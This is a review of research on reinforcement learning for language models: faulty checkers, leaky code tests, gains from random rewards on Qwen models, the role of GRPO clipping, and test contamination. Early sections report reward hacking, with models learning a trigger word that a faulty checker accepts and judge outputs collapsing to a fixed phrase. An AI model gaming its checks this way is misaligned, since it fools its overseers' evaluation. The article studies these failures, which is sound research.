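A developer may have an accurate checker that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using a perfect checker occasionally is enough. For the loopholes that caused a plateau, using it once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For those that caused collapse, using it once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the checker every second step.

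The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to include it in correct responses too, so the faulty checker accepted every response and the steps with that checker produced no updates. From then on, the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker. If one step in ten uses the perfect checker, a 500-step run has 50 such steps.

Average rewards partly explain the difference between the two schedules. With a perfect checker every tenth step, a wrong response containing "python" still earns 0.9 on average, about what a model would earn at the roughly 90% accuracy the clean runs reach. With a perfect checker every second step, the same response earns 0.5 on average, as it did in the earlier experiment where the loophole worked half the time. Averages can't be the full explanation, because the models dropped the trigger in that experiment but mostly kept it under alternation.

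### Leaky tests for real code

The loopholes described so far were artificial or planted. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tests. MBPP has only about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass, while MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang compared the two as rewards for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, using five random seeds and 400 steps for each, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

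The original tests gave 8.4 points of extra reward during training, but the loss on 292 other tasks, scored with the stricter tests, was only 0.2 points. The 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. To look for slower growth, Zhang trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B for 800 steps, with three seeds each. The share of groups in which every rewarded program was a false positive did not rise in either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the experiment could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, it would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

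Zhang gives two reasons for the lack of growth. First, the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training only had to allow them. Second, a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in its group, so training does not favour the wrong one. The second reason cannot be enough by itself, because responses containing "python" also earned no more than correct ones, yet they became more common. Also, in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, and those updates did favour wrong code.

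False positives were common from the first steps, so rarity also fails to explain why the model did not learn to trigger them. A more likely reason is that no single habit would earn the reward across tasks. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task is of no use for the next. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, and a search found no general tricks. Real checkers fare worse when one loophole works on every task. Gupta and Joshi cite a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

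The leak may be more harmful than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed the stricter tests because of faults in those tests. Second, the models learned little from either set of tests. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, while Qwen gained 65 points in the clean arithmetic run. A collapse would still have been obvious, but a plateau could have lowered scores by three points at most.

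## Random rewards on Qwen and other model families

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. True rewards added 29.1 points. The gain from random rewards was unexpected because they carry no information about a response, so a model should learn nothing from them on average. Models trained with half their rewards flipped did gain little or nothing.

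### The random-reward runs

The researchers trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps. For each batch, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems. Each response got a reward of 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise, whatever it contained. The main run used γ = 0.5. The researchers used no KL penalty, a clipping range of 0.2, and eight updates per batch.

Runs with γ at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 also gained 15 to 20 points. In each run, accuracy fluctuated for a while before it rose, and the speed of the rise depended on γ. At γ = 0, all rewards were equal, so training did not change the model.

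In the strangest run, γ = 0.001, so a batch of 1,024 responses contains about one reward on average, and a single rewarded response can determine the whole update. Zhu and Kang's random answer keys produced rewards about as rarely, on the same model and dataset, yet left the model well below its starting accuracy. The difference may come from those keys' bias towards whole numbers, or from clipping, which had no effect in Zhu and Kang's runs.

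The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for true rewards in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved, but only after about 100 steps, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to the 7B model's score, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Rewards other than the true one changed the score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one of its 30 questions. The contrast between the 2024 and 2025 results is one reason other researchers suspect the model had memorized older test questions.

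### Which other models improve

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. They reported that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Under random rewards, the two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat, and the Llama models stayed flat or got worse. Three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, two from Qwen and one based on Llama, barely changed under almost every reward.

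Chen and colleagues found an exception outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, also improved early in training on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on those harder problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the larger models even on DeepScaleR.

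Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how strong a model is on its training questions. The distilled Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but its cause may be response length rather than model strength. Such models write long chains of reasoning, and the researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so training that shortened the responses would let more of them finish.

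Their mathematical argument for the role of strength is weaker. It compares the total centred reward that correct responses would get from a perfect checker with what random rewards give them, and calls the difference damage. If n of G responses are correct, the expected damage is

n(G − n)/G.

In a group of 16 responses, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when either four or twelve are correct, so it shrinks as a model gets stronger only once at least half the responses are correct. The perfect checker's total is also n(G − n)/G, so after the damage, the expected signal is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula can help explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but not why they would improve.

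*Mirage or Method* (2025) also examines when such results occur, across a range of models and tasks. It concludes that the deciding factor is whether the model is already strong on the target task, measured by pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt is evidently not enough to predict which models will improve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.2% and 36.8% on MATH-500, but only the Qwen model improved in Shao and colleagues' runs.

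### Python without an interpreter

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code when solving problems, a habit that could explain the difference between models. Before training, 65.0% of the 7B model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it generated the output itself. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program to compute the square root of 117 and gave the result as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places.

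The researchers call this code reasoning, and conjecture that the model saw many worked solutions with code before reinforcement learning. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, but stopped using code when they rewrote the questions around a different story.

Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. For responses in prose, the researchers report 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% fits the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

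Random rewards gradually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to 59.5%, a gain of 10.1 points, or about half the actual gain.

A breakdown by question at step 150 of the random-reward run, when overall accuracy was 65.0%, shows where the rest came from. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Shao and colleagues published.

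| Style before → after training | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → Python | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Python → prose | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Prose → Python | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All questions | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Questions on which the model switched from prose to Python account for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers, or 82%. Averaged over the rewards, this share was 58.3% for the 7B model and 78.7% for the 1.5B model. Accuracy fell slightly on questions where the model used Python both before and after training, so it did not get better at code reasoning.

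Yet accuracy also doubled on the 33 questions whose responses stayed in prose, which a change of style cannot explain. One possible explanation is that more responses reached a final answer that the checker could find. Before training, it could find one in only 78.9% of responses. Qwen2.5-Math also tends to repeat itself, and responses with code often avoid this. Some of the benefit of switching to Python may therefore come from finishing the response rather than from reasoning in code.

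A direct test would withhold random rewards from responses that contain Python. Shao and colleagues reported such a test for three other rewards but not for random rewards.

### Forcing the model to use Python

Code use could also correlate with accuracy because the model uses code on easier questions. To check, Shao and colleagues made each untrained model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python."

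| Model | Responses with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy in prose | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with the forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | none | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
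| OLMo2-7B | 0% | none | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Without any training, the opening raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points and the 1.5B model's by 24.2 points, but lowered both Llama models' accuracy by more than 20 points. This fits the researchers' account, in which random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math's dominant habit is its more accurate one. Llama has no such habit to strengthen, and OLMo2-7B-SFT's dominant habit is its less accurate one.

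But the sentence does more than change the style. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in 92.2% of its responses. Switching the other 7.8% to Python could have lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points, even if all of those answers had become wrong, but accuracy fell by 19.4 points. The unfamiliar opening must have disrupted the model in some other way, and it may have done the same to Llama. The gains of the Qwen2.5-Math models are easier to interpret, because the 7B model's 64.4% is close to the 60.9% it already achieved with code.

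### How a random reward could favour one habit

Shao and colleagues explain why random rewards in GRPO do not favor correct answers on average, even when a model gets most answers right. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. On average, coin tosses reward six of the correct responses and two of the wrong ones, and leave the same numbers unrewarded. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so rewarded responses get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Six correct responses become more likely and six become less likely, by the same amount.

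The explanation would fail even without the subtraction, because a reward with the same average for every response leaves the average update at zero.

A single run can still drift, and a habit such as writing Python could drift on every question at once. Suppose random updates are equally likely to push the log-odds of using Python up or down. Starting from 65%, the habit would reach 95.6% before it fell to 4.4% in about 60% of runs. The chance of this happening in all four runs with different positive values of γ would be about 13%, so those runs alone cannot rule out luck. Drift would also explain why the gains lasted, because the updates shrink as a habit approaches 0% or 100%.

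However, Shao and colleagues repeated the standard set-up with several random seeds and found consistent gains, which suggests that training pushes the model in one direction. They traced this push to GRPO's clipping rule. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but they proposed clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

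In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms themselves. An algorithm that follows the true policy gradient should leave accuracy flat on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems with four algorithms:

- RLOO subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses in the group from each response's reward. With three rewards in a group of eight, a rewarded response gets 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and an unrewarded one gets 0 − 3/7 = −0.43.
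- REBEL compares pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards.
- PPO and GRPO both use clipping.

With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under true ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

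Mixed results between seeds are consistent with drift. But Oertell and colleagues also tested a much simpler problem, a choice between two options that give the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, developed no preference between them, while GRPO tended towards whichever option was more likely at the start. GRPO's bias is therefore systematic and can occur without a language model or a mathematics benchmark.

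They suspect GRPO's shortcuts, such as clipping and normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be responsible by itself, because a random reward's advantage averages zero for every response with or without the division. RLOO's advantages also equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1). Clipping is therefore the main suspected cause.

### A low starting score

Even a real effect can look larger than it is if the untrained model scores badly for trivial reasons. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues. In most of them, the untrained model's score was well below the official Qwen figures or the results of standardized tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than a properly tested untrained one. In those cases, better prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction could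 have produced the same improvement without training. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely even, because the official Qwen scores come from prompts that include worked examples.

Shao and colleagues' own tests support the concern. They gave untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts, including two from other projects (SimpleRL-Zoo and Sober) and one of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. The last two columns compare each score with the trained models' 70.8% and 78.5%, both measured with the default prompt.

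| Prompt | Readable answers | Accuracy before training | Points below the random-reward model | Points below the true-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 78.9% | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem:" | 72.1% | 55.8% | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Sober | 93.1% | 61.6% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 85.4% | 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Placeholder text | 84.1% | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The meaningless text improved the score by 19.4 points, a result the researchers also featured in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They note that other arbitrary prompts do not always help, so this one is partly a lucky find. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt is a fairer baseline. Random rewards achieve half of the improvement from true rewards when measured from its score, and 74% when measured from the default prompt's score.

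The share of responses with a readable answer explains only part of these differences. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy was 63% with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder text. The Sober prompt produced readable answers most often but did not produce the highest accuracy.

The low baseline affects how much the gain matters, but it does not explain why training on random rewards improved the model's performance at all. The default prompt was the same before and after training, so the improvement must come from changes to the model's parameters. It is unclear whether the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

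### How much of the field relies on Qwen

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Many also include other model families, but their conclusions often depend on the Qwen results. Lambert writes that RLVR shows its largest gains on Qwen2.5 models, and that these models' peculiarities make them messier to do science on.

To see whether this matters for other published methods, Shao and colleagues tested two of them on ten models. One method rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both improved the Qwen models but usually did not improve the others. The methods can probably do better than these results, because the researchers did not tune the settings for each model. Their Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500 after single-example training, while the model trained by the method's developers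 scored 71.2%.

Shao and colleagues recommend a random-reward run as a control in such studies, in the version of their paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. If a new reward improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500 and random rewards do the same, the improvement is not evidence that the new reward contains useful information.

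## Whether clipping explains learning from random rewards

Random rewards do not push a model in any particular direction on average, so if they reliably improve it, some other part of the algorithm must supply the direction. Shao and colleagues think it is GRPO's clipping rule. Chen and colleagues trained the same model with and without clipping and concluded that the rule makes the model's output more predictable but does not cause the gains. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision, two months after Chen and colleagues' reply.

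### How clipping adds a direction

Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Without clipping, the token contributes A × ∇R to the update, where A is the response's advantage and ∇R is the direction that makes the token more likely. When rewards are random, A averages zero regardless of the token, so these contributions also average zero.

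With a clip ratio ε of 0.2, the rule removes contributions with a positive advantage once R exceeds 1.2, and those with a negative advantage once R falls below 0.8. The opposite contributions remain and pull the token back. The expected contribution is therefore

- −μ × ∇R if R is above 1 + ε,
- +μ × ∇R if R is below 1 − ε,
- zero in between,

where μ is half the average size of an advantage, or about 0.48 in groups of 16. This assumes that R does not depend on A. The assumption is reasonable here because each response contributes to only one update, so the earlier updates that moved R came from other responses with their own coin tosses.

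The table applies the rule to a likely and an unlikely token when the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The last three columns give multiples of ∇R.

| Probability when written | Current probability | R | Contribution if A = +1 | Contribution if A = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
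| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The likely token can never reach its upper limit, a probability of 1.08, while the unlikely one reaches its limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude from a similar example that clipping favours tokens that were already likely.

The conclusion holds, but most of the effect probably comes from the unlikely tokens. Clipping doesn't affect the likely token until its log-odds fall by 1.25, which takes its probability down to 0.72. The unlikely token reaches its upper limit after its log-odds rise by 0.19 and its lower limit after they fall by 0.23. If random updates shift log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipping almost never acts on the likely token. It often acts on the unlikely one, where the downward pushes total about 2.5 times the upward ones. The likely token then gains because the probabilities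 must sum to 1.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that the lower clipping limit raises policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, and that the upper limit reduces it. Random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three seeds, agreed with this prediction.

### Training without clipping

As expected, Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. The model's use of Python also rose with clipping.

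They then removed clipping in three ways:

- They switched it off in the code and kept eight updates per batch.
- They used all 1,024 responses in a single update, so that every ratio was 1.
- They cut the batch to 128 responses, which also left one update per batch.

None of these runs reproduced the gains within 650 steps. In shorter runs with several random seeds, accuracy consistently rose with clipping but did not improve on average without it.

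The second and third methods also cut the number of updates per step to an eighth. Their 650 updates equal about 81 standard steps, whereas the main random-reward run had 300. Only the first method keeps the number of updates the same, and its results varied the most, with some runs reaching high accuracy by chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that clipping makes the gains reliable than that clipping is necessary for them.

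Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their unclipped runs often improved, while some clipped runs declined. They also tried tighter clip ratios of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 with either ratio. With groups of eight responses instead of 16, most runs improved, but they fluctuated more.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B also gained 11 points early in training without clipping, so clipping cannot be necessary for every gain. The model later collapsed when its gradients exploded, the kind of instability clipping is meant to prevent.

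| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Default for Qwen2.5-Math | Default of the training software, verl |
| Batch size | 128 responses per update, eight updates per batch | 128, with no unit given |
| Repeated runs | Several seeds for 200 steps | Several runs, six for each tighter clip ratio |
| With clipping | Consistent gains | Some runs improve, others do not |
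| Without clipping | Erratic, with no average gain | Often improves |

Both groups trained on DeepScaleR with 16 responses per question, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues say the main difference is the prompt, and that Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues' list of prompts includes that instruction. They also trained with three different prompts and reported similar final accuracy, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

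The batch size could matter more. If Chen and colleagues' batch size of 128 is the number of questions, each batch has 2,048 responses, and the number of updates per batch is unclear. With fewer updates per batch, the ratios stay closer to 1 and clipping has less effect.

Chance is another possible explanation, and a handful of runs cannot rule it out. Suppose all six clipped runs improved and only three of six unclipped runs did. Even if clipping made no difference, a split this favourable to clipping would occur about 9% of the time. A convincing test would need dozens of paired runs with the same number of updates.

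The experiments by Oertell and colleagues, in which GRPO could raise or lower accuracy considerably, are harder to compare. Chen and colleagues note that these experiments used a different dataset, a batch size of 64, a limit of 1,024 tokens per response and a learning rate one-fifth as large. A smaller learning rate moves the ratios less, so it should weaken any effect of clipping. The short token limit could also cut off many solutions before they reach an answer.

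### A small bias can add up

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to matter. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They split the training objective into an unclipped part and the correction that the upper clipping limit adds. They calculated that, with their settings and responses of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part is at least 17 times as large as the correction in absolute value.

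The smaller bias can still matter because it has a fixed direction and accumulates over many updates. The random part is larger in each update, but it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its contributions mostly cancel. After n independent updates, the random part has grown by a factor of about √n and the bias by a factor of n.

If the ratio were exactly 17 and the bias always pointed the same way, the total bias would equal the total random part after 17² = 289 updates, or about 36 steps with eight updates each. After 300 steps, the bias would be almost three times as large. But 17 is a lower limit. If the true ratio were 170, the two would not be equal until about 29,000 updates, or more than 3,600 steps. The calculation therefore can't settle whether clipping is responsible.

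A clipping rate of 0.1% can also matter. If responses average 1,000 tokens, a batch of 1,024 responses contains about 1,000 clipped tokens. Most of these are probably unlikely tokens, and an unlikely token can be where a response departs from the model's usual approach, for example by starting in prose instead of Python.

### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues' entropy measurements are strong evidence that such a small bias matters. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

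The falling entropy also matches the rising token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. Both groups therefore agree that clipping concentrates the model's choices, but they disagree about whether this makes the model more accurate.

Without clipping, the average update is zero, but entropy can still change. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and a coin toss moves the log-odds up or down by 1.

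- At 50%, the probability moves to 73% or 27%. Either way, one option becomes more likely than the other, so entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58.
- At 90%, the probability moves to 96% or 77%. Entropy becomes 0.17 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. The average is 0.35, slightly above the original 0.33.

For small steps, Chen and colleagues showed that the expected change in entropy is proportional to

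−[1 + (1 − 2β) × ln(β/(1 − β))],

where β is the probability of the first option. Entropy falls on average if β is between 17.6% and 82.4%, and rises if one option is more dominant than that.

To see which case applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled 64 responses to each of 500 questions and estimated the corresponding quantity for many options. The estimate predicted rising entropy on 358 questions, or 72%. It is rough, because 64 samples cover very little of the range of possible long responses, but it agrees with the rise they saw in unclipped training.

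Clipping adds the downward push on unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on the entropy change that includes this effect, but the bound depends on how often clipping occurs and how far the ratios exceed the limit. Both have to be measured in the actual run.

### When a more predictable model is more accurate

Concentrating probability on a model's most likely responses, often called sharpening, improves accuracy if the most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and training squares and rescales these to 78%, 20% and 2%. Accuracy on the question rises by 18 points if the first answer is correct, but falls by 10 points if the second is.

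On a test made up of these two kinds of question, sharpening raises the average score if the favoured answer is correct on more than about 36% of the questions. A strong model on an easy test is well above that level. Some training methods rely on the same effect by rewarding a model's confidence directly.

Chen and colleagues looked for the opposite case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are much harder for it. Accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data, with little overall improvement. In one clipped run, entropy and accuracy fell together, as would happen if the model were becoming more confident in wrong answers.

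Unclipped training on the same problems also had mixed results. Entropy rose, some runs improved and others got worse, and in one run accuracy and entropy increased together. These runs show that entropy alone cannot predict accuracy, but they don't establish Chen and colleagues' stronger conclusion that entropy has no direct causal effect on accuracy. Sharpening could raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, which would leave little connection between average entropy and average accuracy even if sharpening affected every question.

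### Why stronger models might benefit

Chen and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. But their formula for the expected damage, n_c(G − n_c)/G for n_c correct responses in a group of G, gives the same result if the numbers of correct and wrong responses are swapped. Random rewards should therefore do as little damage to a model that is right 10% of the time as to one that is right 90% of the time, yet Chen and colleagues observe that weaker models tend to improve less. Low damage also doesn't explain why a model would improve. Random rewards do little damage to a model that is nearly always right because even rewards from a perfect checker could improve it only slightly.

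Chen and colleagues divide the damage by type of error to distinguish strong models from weak ones. They prove that as the number of correct responses rises above half, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups where false positives outnumber false negatives, and they take this as a reason to expect improvement. But the division does not change the total, and the correct responses as a whole still get no push in either direction on average.

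The theoretical model explains fluctuations in accuracy better. Chen and colleagues observed that accuracy was much steadier in models near 70% than in models near 50%. The variance of the damage, which they give as n_c(G − n_c)/(4G), also falls over this range. But in groups of 16, the standard deviation only falls from 1.00 to 0.92, so something else probably accounts for most of the difference in steadiness.

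### Identical rewards, different models

If improvement depends on how many correct and wrong responses get rewards, two models trained on the same responses with the same rewards should improve by similar amounts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two published checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other came 5 billion tokens later, early in a stage with more carefully selected data.

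Each checkpoint generated responses to synthetic arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the responses and trained both checkpoints on each set, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the best run.

| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best final accuracy | Average gain, in points | Average gain without the best run |
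|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

On the later checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained far more than the earlier one, even without its best run. The damage was the same for both, so it cannot explain this gap. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, a single run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the difference between the two checkpoints.

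These results do not rule out clipping as an explanation. Two models give the same tokens different probabilities, so clipping can affect them differently even when the responses and rewards are the same. The results also fit Shao and colleagues' broader claim that the outcome depends on a model's existing behavior.

The gains also varied widely between checkpoints. When the later checkpoint generated new responses during training, it gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, mostly because four runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across 12 checkpoints from the same stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three.

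In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. Training on these prompts with random rewards still raised one checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Each condition had 32 runs, so a few lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the difference. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

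A meaningless question has no correct answer, so training on it could not have reinforced correct solutions. It must have strengthened something more general, such as working step by step or finishing with a readable answer. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

That change probably involves more than sharpening. Mao and colleagues measured the starting accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If they measured the final accuracy the same way, making those tokens even more likely would not have changed any answers. Scores could then rise only if training changed which token was most likely at some points in the response.

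## Whether the gains come from memorized test questions

Random rewards could also raise a test score by helping a model recall answers it saw in training. MATH-500 and its solutions were on the web before Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models. Researchers use the term "contamination" for overlap between test questions and training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, released in July 2025 and later published at the AAAI-26 conference, argues that contamination is the main reason random and wrong rewards seem to work on Qwen.

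### Completing a question from its first part

The researchers cut each test question short and had the model continue it, always taking the most likely next token. They then counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

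The table shows how many questions each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

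The last two tests are newer than the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 72.2% of the complete ones. It correctly answered 2% of the shortened LiveMathBench questions.

A model can hardly guess the exact wording and numbers of half the questions in a test, so these results are strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500. But some endings are predictable. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 and Llama three. A score of zero doesn't rule out contamination, either, because a model may have seen a reworded question or remember a solution without the question.

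The test also doesn't show that recall caused the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that, before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 72.2% on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns. With the template it scores 50.6%, and training on random rewards brings it most of the way back to 72.2%. The researchers see this as a sign of recall.

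But the template also lowers scores on new questions. Averaged over 16 samples per question, it cuts Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29% on MATH-500 (from 68.5% to 48.8%) and by 39% on LiveMathBench (from 9.5% to 5.8%). Reversing that drop could therefore raise the MATH-500 score without the model recalling any memorized questions.

### Arithmetic problems that no model had seen

To rule out recall, the researchers wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, a collection they call RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

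45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.000365...

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. A reward for exact answers alone would almost never be given, so the true reward was graded:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1).

For the problem above, an answer of 8,600 would earn 0.499 and 9,000 would earn 0.476. The scores in this experiment are average rewards, so a model can get nearly half the maximum by estimating well.

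The researchers compared four rewards:

- With true rewards, the score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.
- With random rewards, two runs were unstable and produced no reliable gain.
- With the model's most common wrong answer as the key, the score stayed flat or rose slightly.
- With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, the score collapsed quickly.

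On MATH-500, random rewards and answer keys made of incorrect majority answers had both clearly helped the same model. On the arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with true rewards.

Qwen's mathematical strength could explain the MATH-500 gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* rules this out because a strong model should also have improved on the new problems, but Qwen is not strong at long calculations. Uninformative rewards produced small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. The ten-step problems were harder, but both sets were new to the model, so contamination can't explain the difference. The experiment also changed the training questions, the reward and the test together, so it can't isolate the effect of having seen the test before.

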